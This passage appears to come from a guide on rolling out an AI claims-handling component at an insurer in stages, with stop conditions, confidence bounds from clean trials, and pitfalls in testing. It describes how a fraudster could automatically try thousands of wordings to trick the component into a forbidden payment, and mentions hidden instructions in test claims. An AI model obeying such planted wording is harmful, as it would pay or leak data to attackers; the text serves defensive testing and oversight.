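| 3. Drafts that staff approve | One claimant's record at a time; can save drafts and proposed payments | No serious error in 3,000 live claims in a row | A draft contains another customer's data, or handlers miss more than one in ten planted errors |
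| 4. Small payments under a cap | Can pay up to €100 to the account on file, 20 times a day | No serious error in 3,000 drafts in a row, counted before handlers correct them, and a successful rehearsal of the stop | A payment reaches the wrong person, or an unexplained surge of payments hits the cap |

**Stage 1** tests whether the barriers and tools work. The insurer can make the invented claims more realistic by adding crumpled receipts, contradictory dates and hidden instructions. If a barrier fails, the component stays off until someone has repaired the fault and repeated the tests, because there is no earlier stage to return to.

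**Stage 2** uses real claims without affecting any customer. The data may still reach the model's supplier, so the insurer has to complete its impact assessment first. Handlers decide the claims as usual, without seeing the component's answers, which could influence them. Software then compares their decisions with those answers. If they differ on 5% of the 300 daily claims, a senior handler has 15 cases to settle, which takes two and a half hours at ten minutes each. The comparison misses errors that the handler and the component both make, so someone should also check a random sample of the claims on which they agree.

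In **stage 3**, the main risk is that handlers stop reading carefully. The insurer can measure this by planting a few wrong drafts each day, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and having software block any that a handler approves. Handlers who miss too many need fewer drafts or a better screen, and the component should return to stage 2 until they have one or the other.

**Stage 4** limits the loss to €2,000 a day even if every payment is wrong. At 20 payments a day, the insurer needs 15 working days to collect 300 results, and it can then raise the number of payments in steps. The software should withdraw the payment permission automatically when there is a reason to step back, because a committee might need days to agree. After the repair, the count of clean cases restarts at zero.

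### What a clean trial proves

The thresholds of 300 and 3,000 come from a simple calculation. Let p be the true rate of serious errors and n the number of independent test cases. The chance that all n cases are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean trial, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

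p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper bound at 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 clean cases. If the true error rate were 1%, a clean run of 300 would happen only about 5% of the time, so the insurer can fairly claim a rate "below 1%", but not a lower one. The shortcut slightly overestimates the bound for small samples. For NTNU's 15 accounts it gives 20%, while the exact figure is 18%.

| Clean cases in a row | Error rate could still be | Serious errors this allows at 300 claims a day | Working days to collect the cases |
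|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3 a day | 1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 10 working days | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 in 100 working days | 100 |

Even after a perfect score on 300 claims, three customers a day could still receive the wrong amount or someone else's data. For the 20 small payments in stage 4, the 3,000 clean drafts suggest at most one serious error in about 50 working days. The insurer could spend 100 days in stage 3 to show a lower rate, but a cap of €2,000 a day is a quicker way to limit the harm.

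Several common mistakes make a trial look better than it is:

- **Repeating the test until it passes.** A component with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-case test. If the insurer tries ten times with fresh cases and changes nothing important, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. It should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and report the failed ones.
- **Counting similar cases separately.** Suppose the 300 invoices come from ten shops and the component's errors depend only on a shop's layout. The trial has then tested ten cases, and up to 26% of layouts could still cause errors.
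- **Missing errors.** If reviewers notice only 80% of serious errors, 300 apparently clean cases are worth about 240, and the bound rises to 1.25%.

A trial with one error still has value, since one error in 300 cases gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the error rate. The insurer should still find out what caused the error, because one disclosed medical report may matter more than the percentage.

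### Why attackers and new models break the calculation

The calculation assumes that future claims resemble the test cases, but an attacker will deliberately send claims that don't. Suppose one wording in 10,000 can trick the component into a forbidden action. A test with 300 randomly chosen wordings would have a 3% chance of finding one. But a fraudster could rent the same model from its supplier, guess at the insurer's standing instructions and try 10,000 wordings automatically, which would give him about a 63% chance of finding one that works. If he found one, he could use it every time, and the failure rate for his e-mails could be close to 100%, even though the average over all possible wordings would still be one in 10,000.

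Ordinary claims from a quiet month may contain no attacks, so 3,000 clean ones provide no evidence that the component resists manipulation. Attackers also have little reason to target a component whose outputs nobody uses, and their interest begins in stage 4, when it can pay them. Before then, the insurer should hire people to attack it, adapting each attempt to the last. Even if they fail, a better attacker might still succeed, so the limits outside the model have to stay in place.

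Changing the model also invalidates the calculation, because the clean cases came from the old version. A new version may make fewer errors overall but fail on handwritten invoices that the old one read correctly. Changes to the standing instructions, the tools or the search index can have the same effect. The insurer should ask its supplier for a fixed model version and for notice before the supplier withdraws it.

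When a new version arrives, the insurer can first run it overnight on several thousand stored claims. Some of these should be claims that developers have not used to improve the instructions. The new version can then spend ten working days in stage 2 while the old one continues to handle claims. If the supplier withdraws the old version without warning, the handlers have to take over all claims until the new one has passed.
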